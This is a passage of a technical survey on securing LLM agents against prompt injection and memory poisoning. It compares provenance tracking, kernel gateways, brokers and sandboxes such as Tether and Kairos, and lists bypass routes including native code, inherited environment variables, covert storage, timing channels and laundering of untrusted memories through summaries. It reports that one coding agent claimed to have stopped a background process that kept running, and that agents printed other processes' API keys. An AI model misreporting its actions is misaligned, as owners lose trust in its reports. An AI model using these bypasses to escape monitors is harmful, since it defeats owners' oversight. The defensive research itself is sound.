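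Showing where the data came from appears to help, but reviewers with the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The linked screen's adjusted advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The conditions were unusually favourable, since half the requests were unsafe and participants had only twelve to judge. An owner who sees thirty mostly harmless requests a day may pay less attention. At 33 seconds each, reviewing them would take her more than sixteen minutes.

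These results limit how much protection an attestation can give. The digest guarantees that the runtime performs the action the owner approved, but not that she understood it. Maloyan and Namiot propose showing her all the data behind the digest, and they acknowledge that people will make mistakes when there is a lot of it. That data includes the causal set, which a developer could use to show her that the web address came from a stranger's email.

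*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests reducing user fatigue by letting an agent remember the user's choice. One-time attestations rule this out because a remembered "yes" to one scheduled job could later cover another job with an attacker's address. To ask less often without reusing approvals, the runtime must determine more precisely which sources matter to which action.

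### Tracking influence more precisely

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, replace the yes-or-no question of influence with a weight. Each memory c has links to the parent entries p that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p contributed. Trust runs from 0 for fully trusted content to 3 for outside content. A new memory takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold θ:

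trust(c) = max over p of 1[w(p, c) > θ] · trust(p)

The bracketed term is 1 when the weight is above the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Suppose θ is 0.3 and the agent writes the dentist note with the newsletter in its context. The note stays trusted if the newsletter's weight is 0.1, but gets level 3 if the weight is 0.5.

The weights can come from a second language model that estimates each parent's influence, or from the first model's attention values if the developer has access to them. The simplest option is to give every parent a weight of 1, but this brings back the over-tagging.

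Repeated summarising can cause a memory derived from outside text to lose its untrusted label. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gives a weight of 0.9 to the first step and multiplies it by 0.7 at each further step. By the fifth step, the weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the memory becomes trusted. Their default setting also trusts an entry with no recorded parent, so an attack succeeds if the runtime omits the link to the parent. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on such entries, but it also blocked a legitimate email instruction that the user had saved directly. More precise tracking therefore needs complete mediation just as much, and it also depends on accurate weights.

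They also propose judging each argument of a call separately. For a bank transfer, the policy might accept a recipient from a trusted bill or a fresh request by the user, but not from a stranger's to-do item. The stranger's text can stay in the context without blocking the payment. In the health-check case, such a policy would still refuse an address from the email but allow a job that reports to an address the owner supplied.

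Ouyang and Hou compared this approach with tagging the whole context on 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. Tagging the whole context allowed none of the actions, while judging the arguments separately completed 9 and kept the attacker's value out of all 13. The gate replaced the attacker's value with the correct one where trusted evidence supplied it. The cases were scripted and the sources already labelled, so the results show what the rule can do with good labels, but not how often a real agent would have them.

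In a test with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex made the attacker's call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%. In six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary agent tasks with injected attacks, substitution blocked every attack. The agent completed five of the tasks with substitution and two without a defence. The test harness supplied the correct bill details as trusted evidence, but a real installation would have to get them from a bank or another authenticated source.

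### A limit on the authority of memories

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, begin with the way agents rewrite what they store. A web page might tell an agent to resume a certain workflow in future. After the agent summarises this instruction, its memory may describe the workflow as the user's established practice. The text no longer looks like an injection and appears to have the user's authority.

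One defence, a "non-amplification firewall", prevents a summary from having more authority than its source. Each claim in a memory gets at most the authority of its least authoritative supporting source. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown content, external content, trusted tools, user history, content the user has confirmed, and system content. Reading requires at least the authority of external content, and navigation requires at least the authority of user history. Purchases, changes to credentials and other actions with outside effects require the user's confirmation.

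The firewall then connects each proposed call to the memories that support it. It looks first for explicit references to memories, and otherwise matches details such as web addresses, files and account names. If several memories match, it uses the trust level of the least trusted one. The dentist note would therefore not affect a payment to the electricity company, even if both were in the context.

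When the model Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, attacks succeeded in 93% of 30 synthetic cases without a defence and in none with the firewall. The firewall also allowed all 12 legitimate actions, but each already had a recorded confirmation from the user. The result shows that the firewall allows confirmed actions, but not how often users would have to confirm an action.

The record of sources also has to be complete and accurate, because missing records mostly block legitimate actions and false ones let attacks through. When Xu and colleagues removed provenance from 20% of records, no unauthorised action got through, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions succeeded. Forging 10% of confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and falsely lowering the risk level of 10% of actions let 11.2% through.

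Both systems also give up some of the protection that tagging the whole context provides. Suppose a stranger's email persuades the agent to pay a genuine bill twice. The recipient and amount come from trusted evidence, so a check on those arguments alone may find nothing wrong. The email influenced the decision to pay, which is the kind of influence *Ghost in the Agent* describes. Tagging the whole context would catch it, but would also mean asking about many innocent payments.

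Another approach keeps untrusted data out of the model's view. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, some systems replace the data with variables that the runtime can track, which reduces over-tagging without relying on estimates of influence. This suits an agent that forwards an attachment without reading it, but helps less when the agent has to read an email to decide what to do.

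### What the checks cost

Recording and checking sources takes little computing time. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements, saving a memory with its signature and history took about 0.2 milliseconds, and verifying eight retrieved memories took about 0.7 milliseconds. A call to a large model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. But these measurements exclude the optional judge of influence, which adds a model call for every memory the agent saves.

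*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured four memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. The test used 750 turns and 255 questions from five long conversations and repeated each condition three times. A pattern filter and a provenance check added no tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. A model that screened each turn for anomalies added 1.5%, a model that judged each retrieved memory added 3.0%, and all four defences together added 4.5%.

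None of them measurably reduced answer accuracy, although the uncertainty of 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points could hide a small loss. The model that judged retrieved memories withheld at least one from 14.9% of questions, and a review of 50 withheld memories found good reason to withhold only two. Most of the withheld memories made no difference to the answer, so the accuracy figures do not reflect those errors.

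Some defences have much greater drawbacks. Sharma's system signs each memory when the server saves it, which stops an attacker from inserting entries directly into the database. A legitimate user's harmful entry also gets a valid signature, so the system adds a second step. It answers each question five times from different random samples of memories, has a model judge each answer, and uses the most common verdict. Adding this step lowered performance on ordinary questions from 90% with signatures alone to 85%, and required several extra model calls per question.

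None of these figures measures the burden of over-tagging. For a design that tags the whole context, that burden is the number of approvals it would require in a normal week, which matters more than what these studies measured. In Bhowmik's study, the provenance check could never trigger because the conversations had no record of origin and the software treated every turn as the user's. The agent also only answered questions, so it had no consequential actions for an owner to approve.

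## Where the check runs: library, separate process, kernel or resource

How well a rule protects an owner depends partly on where its code runs. A check that refuses scheduled jobs containing a stranger's address could be a function inside the runtime, a separate program that relays the runtime's requests, part of the operating system, or a condition set by the service that receives the request. These positions differ in who could alter or skip the check, what information is available to it, and how much delay it adds.

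### A library in the agent's own process

A process is a running program together with its memory. The operating system keeps processes out of each other's memory, but code within one process can usually read and change anything the process holds. Suppose a developer imports a safety library with no faults into the program that runs her agent. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) points out that other code in that process can still skip the library, replace its functions or change its answer before the program acts on it.

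A check can constrain other code only if the processor or the operating system denies that code some power that it grants to the checker. A stricter library doesn't solve the problem, because any added safeguard shares memory with the code it checks, and that code can change it.

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to control. Son treats the agent as code running beside the library. However, the language model has no access to the runtime's memory, so it cannot disable a hook there, although a plugin loaded into the same process can. A shell command runs as a separate process and normally cannot reach that memory, but it often runs under the owner's account and may be able to edit the files from which the runtime loads its hooks at the next start.

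The advantage of running the check inside the runtime is that it can read a memory entry, its source tag and the causal set for a proposed action. Maloyan and Namiot's design depends on this access.

### Refused by one tool, allowed by another

In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, the shell could complete a write that the file tool had refused. It could also reach internal network hosts, because no policy governed outgoing connections.

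Li and colleagues call a protection "degraded" if it depends on the model's cooperation or if another path bypasses it. They consider a degraded protection more dangerous than none, because the system appears protected. Of the 116 operating-system mechanisms they looked for in agents, they classed 26 as degraded and 65 as missing. Only 11 had an equivalent that worked essentially the same way. Four of those were protections, all at the boundary between the agent and the host machine.

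They also audited eleven kinds of defence against Anderson's criteria. Five of their ratings show the pattern:

| Defence | Non-bypassable | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks on tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules in a dedicated policy language, enforced at runtime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
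| Sandbox on the host machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Li and colleagues reconcile the rating for hooks with the seemingly contradictory file experiment by stating that a check outside the model is non-bypassable "only for the path it covers". On that path, the hook runs regardless of what the model writes, whereas a rule in the prompt is not guaranteed to be applied on any path. The rating therefore depends on which paths the boundary includes.

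The same limit applies to every "yes" in the table, including those for sandboxes. Li and colleagues also use "verifiable" differently from Anderson. They ask whether someone can check the policy in advance, while he asked whether the mechanism was small enough to analyse in full. A large virtual-machine program with a simple policy could therefore meet their definition but not Anderson's.

### A proxy in a separate process

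A proxy checks each of the agent's requests, then forwards or refuses it. If the proxy runs under a different account or on a different machine, the operating system prevents the agent's code from changing the proxy's memory. A separate process under the same account gives weaker protection, because programs with the same permissions can often stop each other or edit each other's settings.

A separate proxy also needs a way to force requests through it. A firewall rule can redirect all outgoing traffic to the proxy, or the proxy can hold the only password that the destination accepts. A hook script that the runtime starts as a separate program has neither safeguard. The runtime's code determines whether the script starts and whether its result takes effect, so a plugin that can change that code can bypass the script.

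A proxy can examine only what reaches it. An MCP proxy receives the tool's name and arguments, and a web proxy receives the address and, if it can decrypt the traffic, the request body. Neither can determine which memory led to the request unless the runtime attaches a record of it, and the proxy's check then depends on that record being accurate.

### How a kernel check and a sandbox work

The kernel is the core of the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, an ordinary program must make a system call, which switches the processor into a privileged mode and passes the request to the kernel. A Python script and a compiled plugin usually open files through the same system calls, so one check in the kernel can cover both.

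A sandbox uses this arrangement to limit a whole process. A container gives the process a restricted view of the machine's files, network and other processes, but the process still uses the machine's main kernel, so an attacker must find a flaw in that kernel to escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and its programs can reach only the files and connections the host provides. To escape it, an attacker must find a flaw in the software or hardware that separates it from the host.

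Some sandboxes also place a copy-on-write layer over the files. Programs read the originals, but the layer stores their changes separately. The host can later apply those changes or discard them.

### Governed MCP: a gateway in the kernel

Son's system puts the check in the kernel of a purpose-built operating system, Anima OS. Its agents run as WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program can affect the outside world only through functions its host supplies, and Anima OS supplies 18 of them, for files, the network, MCP tools and other services. Calls to functions with side effects go through a gateway in the kernel. The agent cannot address the gateway's memory, so it cannot replace the check the way a program could replace a library it imports.

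An MCP tool call passes through six layers:

1. The gateway compares the call with the tool's declared format.
2. It checks whether the agent's trust level permits the tool.
3. It applies a limit on how often the agent may use that tool.
4. It searches the arguments for known injection patterns.
5. It uses a language model to classify the call as safe or dangerous.
6. It applies twelve fixed rules, such as a ban on shell commands that touch the system's password file.

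In the fifth layer, the gateway reads the model's scores for the possible answers instead of waiting for it to write a reply. It denies the call if the model answers "dangerous" with confidence above 0.90. If the confidence is between 0.70 and 0.90, the gateway logs a warning and lets the call continue to the fixed rules. If the model is unavailable, the gateway denies every tool call.

In Son's measurements inside Anima OS, the five layers that don't use a model, plus the audit log, take 11.3 microseconds per call. The model layer takes about 358 milliseconds with Qwen2.5-7B, roughly 30,000 times as long, when run with conventional software on the same hardware. Inside Anima OS, classification averaged about 2.6 seconds on a separate set of longer prompts. The gateway classifies one call at a time, so even at 358 milliseconds it can handle only about 2.8 calls per second across all agents.

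On 101 test calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full gateway stopped 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly stopped 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the slow layer's model, it stopped only 10 of the dangerous calls. Putting the check in the kernel ensures that the model judges each call, but it doesn't make the judgement reliable.

None of the layers uses the provenance of the arguments, so the model would have to detect the health-check attack without the information that the web address came from a stranger's email.

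Putting the check in the kernel also makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. Anima OS's kernel has about 194,000 lines of Rust, and any of it could alter the gateway, so all of it is part of the trusted computing base. GCOS III, which Anderson judged too large to verify, had a comparable number of machine instructions, and a line of Rust often compiles to several instructions. The compiler that confines the WebAssembly agents must also work correctly. Son also discloses that some system calls from programs outside WebAssembly do not yet reach the gateway.

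### A resource that accepts only the broker

A cloud provider can refuse an agent's request however the agent sends it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) uses this to control agents that manage cloud systems. The design gives the credentials for making changes to a separate program, the broker, rather than to the agent. The cloud service rejects changes that don't come through the broker, so an agent can't make changes by bypassing it.

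Suppose an agent wants to open port 443 in a firewall. It first submits the exact change to an approval system, which issues a signed certificate. Before acting on the certificate, the broker makes these checks:

- The signature is genuine, and the certificate has not expired.
- The request matches the approved operation, target and details.
- Nobody has revoked the certificate or changed the policy since the approval.
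- The firewall's current state still matches the state on which the approval rested.
- Nobody has used the certificate's single-use number before.

The broker then obtains a temporary credential limited to that operation, makes the change and records the outcome. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the minimum there. When cloud permissions cannot express a limit, such as a particular port number, a proxy that the broker controls checks the details before forwarding the request.

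The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change that takes 12.5 milliseconds directly, and 136.9 milliseconds to an Amazon firewall change that takes 85. Most of the delay came from reading the current state and obtaining the credential. The delay is acceptable for occasional firewall changes, but not for a control system that must react within microseconds.

He and Yu tested nine kinds of invalid request or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker let no unauthorised change through. However, none of the nine was a request that bypassed the broker and went straight to the cloud service. The design assumes that the service rejects such requests, so an administrator's password left in the agent's environment by mistake would let the agent bypass the broker. The broker will also carry out a harmful change if the approval system certifies it.

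An always-on agent could use the same arrangement for its owner's bank or mail account if only the broker holds a credential the provider accepts. Local memory is harder to protect this way, because an ordinary file on a laptop has no service in front of it that can refuse the agent's requests. A developer would have to move the memories into a separate store and deny the agent direct access to it.

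### What each check can observe

The four positions compare as follows:

| Position | Who could alter or skip the check | What the check can examine | Example of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the runtime | Other code in the process; commands that can edit its files | Memories, source tags and tool calls | Ouyang and Hou: about 0.7 ms to verify eight memories |
| Separate proxy | Programs with control of the proxy; traffic on another route | The contents and destination of each request | He and Yu: 8.5 ms for a fixed-policy check on Kubernetes |
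| Kernel or sandbox | Whoever controls the host or finds a flaw in the isolation | Files, bytes, processes and connections | Son: 11.3 µs without a model, about 358 ms with one |
| Resource | The service's administrators; holders of other valid credentials | The final request | He and Yu: 28.2 ms on Kubernetes, 136.9 ms on Amazon's cloud |

These delays cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the positions by speed. Asking a model to judge the action adds far more delay than moving a simple check into another process.

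There is also a tradeoff between checking every access and knowing what each access means. In the health-check attack, a hook in the runtime can trace a memory to a stranger's email. But if the agent writes a script and runs it, the hook receives only the command that starts the script, which isn't enough to reliably predict which files the script will open or where it will send them.

A kernel check can observe those files and connections as the script uses them, but it sees the memory only as bytes in a file. It may not be able to identify the sender of the original email either, because messages from Alice and from a stranger can arrive through the same connection to the same mail server.

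Governed MCP avoids part of this trade-off. Its gateway runs in the kernel but receives tool names and arguments, because Anima OS gives its agents no lower-level interface. But an existing agent such as Claude Code would need substantial changes to run on Anima OS. Two other systems support ordinary programs and try to infer the missing meaning from what those programs do.

### Tether: run the command, then decide whether to keep it

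*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each shell command in a sandbox with a copy-on-write layer instead of predicting what the command will do. It records the command's system calls and holds its web requests at a proxy. It then translates the records into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and tests them against a policy. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the file changes. Otherwise it discards them.

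Tether also keeps labels between commands. In one example, a company's server inventory is sensitive and a status report is public. Tether allows the agent to upload the report. The agent then copies the inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because copying gave the report the inventory's label. A rule that examined only the command would have treated both uploads the same way.

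Let σ(r) be the label of file r and T the label of the agent's context. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as strict as both. The main updates are:

- Reading r into the context changes T to T ⊔ σ(r).
- Writing to r from the context changes σ(r) to σ(r) ⊔ T.
- Copying r to another file gives that file σ(r), combined with any label on its new location, and leaves T unchanged.

An agent can therefore move a secret file without marking its whole context as secret. The labels can also record whether content is trusted. If the agent saves text from an untrusted website, the new file becomes untrusted, and so does the context of any agent that later reads it. This recovers rough provenance, but the labels identify the source as a file or network address, not a person. Tether would need help from the runtime to distinguish Alice's emails from a stranger's.

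System calls do not show exactly how data moves within a program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed from the first to the second, even if the script wrote something unrelated. A broad text search can therefore count as reading every secret file it opens.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews proposed commands, blocked 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs with its default rules. Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, where observing the command's effects should help most.

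The perfect score covers only attacks in which Tether could trace and model every action, which excludes background processes and database operations. It also leaves out attacks that broke no rule about data flow, such as harmful code placed in a permitted file. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. They refined their policy using benchmark runs, so a new installation might produce more errors.

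In a separate test, an AI agent tried to defeat Tether with actions within its scope. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, partly because the tracing missed hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of fixes, none of its attempts succeeded. The tracing tool slowed the experiments significantly, but Sistla and colleagues give no figure for the delay per command.

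### Kairos: hold an effect until more evidence arrives

Sometimes even a complete account of a command doesn't show whether it is harmful. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows a stranger's setup guide and installs a script that runs whenever the agent saves changes to a code project. Legitimate projects use such scripts too, so refusing the script would prevent ordinary work, but allowing it could leave an attacker's code in the project.

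Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine. The owner's project folder, the network and the owner's terminal are the only channels to the outside, and each leads through a monitor on the host. For each effect, such as a file write or a web request, the monitor applies these rules:

- It refuses the effect if an explicit rule forbids it.
- It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as its destination, came from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data.
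- It defers every other effect.

Kairos puts a deferred file write in a copy-on-write layer, where the agent can use the new file while the owner's folder stays unchanged. It defers a web request that would change something elsewhere by giving the agent a temporary substitute for the reply. A request to fetch information cannot wait because the agent needs the real reply, so Kairos decides it immediately.

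In the setup-guide example, the agent continues and saves its changes, which runs the stranger's script. The script tries to send away a private key, and the policy blocks the attempt. This is evidence that the script is harmful, so the separate language model that decides on deferred effects discards it. Hempel and colleagues also let a person make this decision.

Holding effects adds little delay. Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each permitted web request. On AgentDojo, the extra model calls increased token use by 17.7% in harmless runs and 33.6% under attack.

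Kairos reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its harmless tasks with Kairos, compared with 82.7% without a defence. A version that refused every uncertain effect completed only 42.7% and was not measurably safer. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, the agent under attack completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos, compared with a published 55.5% without it. The agent did particularly badly when it had to continue past several held effects.

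These scores do not test the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to pass each tool call to the monitor, and their policy specified which argument held the destination. A monitor outside a real virtual machine would instead receive file operations and web requests, without the tool names. The results therefore support the method of deciding and deferring, but they do not show how accurate it would be with the information available at a real boundary.

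Kairos traces provenance by matching values. If the address in a request also appears in the owner's instructions, the monitor treats it as trusted. If the monitor can't match the address, it defers, which errs on the side of caution. Matching is riskier for sensitive data, because an agent can prevent a match by encoding a secret before sending it. Hempel and colleagues therefore guarantee only that effects pass through the monitor, not that it always makes the right decision.

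The health-check attack would be a hard case for Kairos. Kairos would defer a report to the attacker's address, but the owner asked for the health check described in the note, so the deciding model might treat her request as approval of the address. In another benchmark, 8.8% of attacks succeeded when attackers adapted their text to Kairos. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

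Kairos also monitors only the project folder, not files elsewhere in the virtual machine, where an agent may keep its memories and skills. A stranger's text could change those files without being checked, although Kairos would still check any later effect outside the virtual machine. To mediate memory itself, the developer would have to put those files behind the monitored channel or keep hooks in the runtime.

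Hempel and colleagues regard checks on tool calls and checks at the boundary as complementary. The runtime could record that a memory came from a stranger and pass this to the boundary monitor, which could then check a later request more strictly. Because a compromised runtime could remove or forge the record, the monitor should use it only to refuse or defer an effect.

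## What escapes the hooks: native code, environment variables and side channels

Maloyan and Namiot name four kinds of operation that escape their ten hooks: calls to native code, "side-channel storage", environment variables that the runtime did not supply, and the state of browser plugins. Some of these let content reach the model without a record and others let code act without a check, so a defence against one problem may not prevent the other.

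### Unseen reads and unseen effects

An unseen read occurs when content reaches the model and no hook records its source. The gate still runs, but it uses an incomplete record, as happens in the health-check attack when the retrieval hook is missing. An unseen effect occurs when code changes a file or sends a message and no gate runs, so the runtime never checks the record of sources, even though that record may be complete.

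Suppose Alice installs a calendar plugin that contains a compiled library. If the library reads her memory files directly and the plugin returns some of their text, the runtime records that text as the plugin's output and loses the tags on the original text. If the library sends the text to a server itself, the outbound gate never runs.

### Native code

A hook in a language runtime works because the language's own functions call it. Python's standard function for opening a file, for example, triggers the hook before it opens the file. Programs can also call compiled libraries through a foreign function interface (FFI), either for speed or to reach hardware that the language doesn't support. A compiled library runs in the same process but can open the file by calling the operating system directly, without triggering the hook.

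The designers of several language runtimes acknowledge that runtime hooks miss system calls made by native code. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed the audit hooks that Python adopted in version 3.8. For each listed event, such as opening a file or connecting to a network address, Python passes the event's name and arguments to the hook, which can stop the operation by raising an error. Programs cannot remove a hook once they have added it. The events include loading a native library and looking up a function in it. A hook can therefore refuse the library, but it receives no events for the system calls the library makes after loading.

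Dower writes of *PEP 578*, "This is not sandboxing", and notes that every past attempt to sandbox Python's main implementation failed. Ordinary programs need powerful functions, such as the one that compiles text into code, and restricted programs have too many indirect ways to reach them. Heimes (2019), who had the final decision on the proposal, conceded in the mailing-list discussion that "we cannot provide a fully secure hook for native code" and asked for a best-effort hook.

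Deno, a runtime for JavaScript, denies programs access to files, the network and other programs unless the owner grants it. Deno's *Security and permissions* states that the runtime enforces these permissions in the JavaScript layer. A native library runs in the same process and can make system calls directly, so it can do anything the operating system allows that process to do. The document advises owners to treat permission to load native libraries as full access. It gives the same advice about permission to start other programs, because a new program doesn't inherit the restrictions. A script allowed to start Deno can start a second copy with every permission.

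Node.js, another JavaScript runtime, has a similar permission system that owners can turn on. In version 26, it blocks native add-ons, FFI and child processes unless the owner allows them. A copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify compares the system to a seat belt, because it prevents trusted code from causing harm by accident but doesn't guarantee protection against malicious code.

Java is moving towards the same kind of control. *JEP 472* (Pressler, 2023) introduced warnings about native access, ahead of a later release that will restrict it by default. The restricted steps are loading a native library and connecting a Java method to native code, as quoted in a code-review message (Ihse Bursie, 2024, *RFR*). According to Oracle (2024), the application's developer must approve such access, but the aim is not to restrict what native code does once a program calls it.

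All four runtimes let the developer decide whether to admit native code, but not what it can do afterwards. In an agent runtime, approving a plugin with a compiled part therefore gives it access to everything the runtime's process can reach. The signed list of permitted actions in the strictest version of Maloyan and Namiot's design would not change this. Even if the list forbids the plugin from using the network, a gate can check only the actions that reach it.

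Moving the permission decision into another process doesn't help with native code either. Deno can send each permission request to a separate broker program, and it stops the agent's process if the broker fails to answer properly. But when a native library makes its own system calls, Deno doesn't send the broker a request for them.

Some code also loads before the checks apply. Deno loads the modules in a program's initial imports without checking permissions, even from remote addresses, but it does check what those modules do once they run. In version 24, Node.js starts its permission system only after setting up its environment, and the restrictions don't carry over to worker threads. Python partly addresses this problem by letting an administrator install a hook before the interpreter starts.

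A limit that the operating system enforces on the whole process covers native code. Deno recommends adding an operating-system sandbox and a virtual machine when running untrusted code. The language-level hook is still worth keeping for the context it provides. In Dower's example, the operating system may report that a program is listening on port 5678 but not which events led to this.

### Programs that keep running

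A hook on shell commands runs when a command starts, but the program that the command launches may continue for hours. Li and colleagues tested whether three coding agents could stop such programs. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Codex CLI stopped its task correctly. Each result held in all five runs.

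A process that outlives its task can act without triggering another hook, and the owner may believe it has ended. The runtime therefore needs control over the process and everything it started. Running each task in its own container provides that control, since shutting down the container ends every program inside it.

### Environment variables

Environment variables are named text values that a process receives when it starts, usually copied from the process that started it. They hold settings such as an API key, the folders to search for programs or a server's address. A program reads them without making a tool call, so a hook on tool calls doesn't run.

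Maloyan and Namiot count "seeded" variables, which the runtime supplies, as artifacts. When the runtime puts such a variable's value in the context, the value joins the record of what the model has read. Inputs that the owner installed carry the owner's tag. Variables that the runtime inherits have no such record.

An inherited environment variable can change the effect of an approved action even if the model never reads the variable. Suppose a variable makes the agent's web library send all traffic through a particular server. The model proposes a request to Alice's bank, and the gate checks the bank's address and approves the request. The library then sends it through the other server. The variable may not count as an artifact, because its text never enters the context. A variable that changes the search path can similarly make the runtime load a different program with the same name as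 the intended one.

Environment variables can also determine which permission check runs. Deno reads the address of its permission broker from an environment variable and, when that variable is set, ignores the permissions given on the command line. This is reasonable if only the owner controls how Deno starts, but an agent that can edit the owner's shell startup files may gain some of that control.

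The same files can cause wrong tags. If a stranger's guide leads the agent to add a variable to the owner's shell configuration, the runtime may inherit that variable at its next start. A runtime that labels its whole starting environment as the owner's would then give the stranger's value the owner's tag. The file-write gate should refuse the original edit, but an edit made through an unmediated path would have the same result. A developer can avoid this by starting the runtime and each tool with only a short, fixed list of variables.

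Li and colleagues found that, under all three coding agents, one process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including API keys. When asked to read such a secret, the model printed it in all five runs with Codex CLI and four of five with Claude Code, but masked it every time with Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's behaviour, not to any protection in the products. All three products used the same model, so their different prompts and tools may have influenced its behaviour.

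An application's own rules may not prevent access to environment variables. *CVELIST:CVE 2024 34346*, Vulners' copy of a public vulnerability record, describes how broad permission to read files in Deno could also expose environment variables, because some systems present them as files. Deno's separate permission for environment variables did not cover reading them this way. Separate user accounts or containers can keep one tool's secrets from another. A broker can hold a secret so that it is never placed in the agent's environment.

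### Hidden storage

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) traces the study of covert channels to Lampson's 1973 paper on confinement and divides them into storage channels, which use shared state, and timing channels, which use observable delays. Maloyan and Namiot don't define their term "side-channel storage". It presumably means any place that the runtime doesn't treat as a store but where one piece of code can leave information for another.

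A file's name, size or existence can carry information, just as its contents can. Memory hooks don't run for these because the developer attached the hooks only to the stores she had listed.

Some overlooked data stores are ordinary runtime features. Deno lets separate runs of the same application share data through a built-in cache and database. A plugin could write text there in one session and read it in the next without using the agent's memory. Son discloses six system calls in Anima OS that reach resources without passing through the gateway. Judging by their names, they store and fetch data, set and get named values, and send and receive messages. With each pair, one program could write data that another later reads, and the gateway would check neither call. Son also excludes agents that cooperate through shared memory, because the gateway checks their calls but not the data they share.

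Maloyan and Namiot's design deliberately includes an exception of this kind by letting the agent write files in its scratch space without permission. If the runtime empties that space after each session, text left there cannot influence a later one. If it doesn't, an agent could save instructions from a stranger's email there and open the file in a later session. The runtime may detect the text when the file tool returns it, but it can't trace the text to the email unless it also records writes to scratch space.

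Giving each task a fresh scratch area and its own databases removes many of these stores, but a developer is unlikely to find them all, particularly on a machine where the agent shares files and services with the owner's other programs.

### Timing

A program can also learn from how long an operation takes. In Son's gateway, the fixed layers respond far faster than the layer that uses a model, so an agent that measures the delay might learn which kind of rule blocked its call, even if the refusal includes no reason. Because calls queue for the model, an unusually long wait may also reveal that another agent is active.

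Hooks normally receive an action's name and arguments, but not the information its delay can carry. Son puts channels that use delay or argument size outside the system's scope and notes that the gateway does not pad its response times. Padding would delay fast responses until they took as long as slow ones. Permitted calls already wait for the model, so this would mostly slow refusals. But the model takes longer on longer prompts, so hiding the difference completely would require making every response take as long as the slowest.

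A delay usually conveys little information at a time, which may be enough to reveal whether a particular file exists, but sending fifty emails this way would be slow. For most owners, native code and unrecorded files probably deserve attention first.

### What a refusal reveals

A monitor can leak information even when it correctly refuses a request. In one of Chinaei's examples, an agent tries to read a salary record, and the monitor refuses and returns none of it. The refusal may still show that the record exists and that somebody considers it sensitive. If the agent then mentions this in an email to an outsider, it leaks information about a record it never read. A series of refusals can reveal more, such as which resources the policy protects.

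A refused call can influence the agent's next call, but tracking data through successful calls misses this influence because the refused call produced no data. Chinaei's monitor, ARM, therefore records each refused call and draws a "counterfactual edge" from it to the next call, indicating that the next call might have been different without the refusal. ARM cannot observe the model's reasoning, so it assumes this influence and blocks the next call.

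Chinaei built three attacks, each to exercise one feature of ARM, and compared ARM with a baseline that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the agent's tool history. ARM blocked all three attacks, one of which used a refusal, and the baseline blocked none. Each evaluation took less than a millisecond. Chinaei ran no large benchmark with live models and did not measure how often ARM blocks harmless calls.

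The rule about the next call can block a harmless action that happens to follow a refusal, and Chinaei acknowledges that it can miss a leak that comes several calls later. Worse, the printed algorithm, read literally, would block every call for the rest of the session after one refusal, because each blocked call counts as a new refusal. The admission that delayed leaks can get through suggests that Chinaei didn't intend this, but a developer who follows the printed version would need to add a rule that stops the repeated blocking.

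Maloyan and Namiot's broader tagging would stop some of these leaks without any record of refusals. If a stranger's web page contained an instruction to try the salary record, that page is still in the context when the agent writes the email. The email therefore has an untrusted source, and the gate blocks it unless the owner approves. Systems that check each argument separately are more exposed, because the text of the email may match no recorded source.

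A developer can also reduce what refusals reveal by returning the same message whether a file is forbidden or absent. This makes honest mistakes harder to diagnose, and an attacker may still be able to tell the two cases apart by their timing.

### Browser state

Agents often use the owner's web browser, which keeps its own store of logins, cookies and data saved by extensions. Maloyan and Namiot list browser plugin state among the operations that escape their hooks but do not analyse it further.

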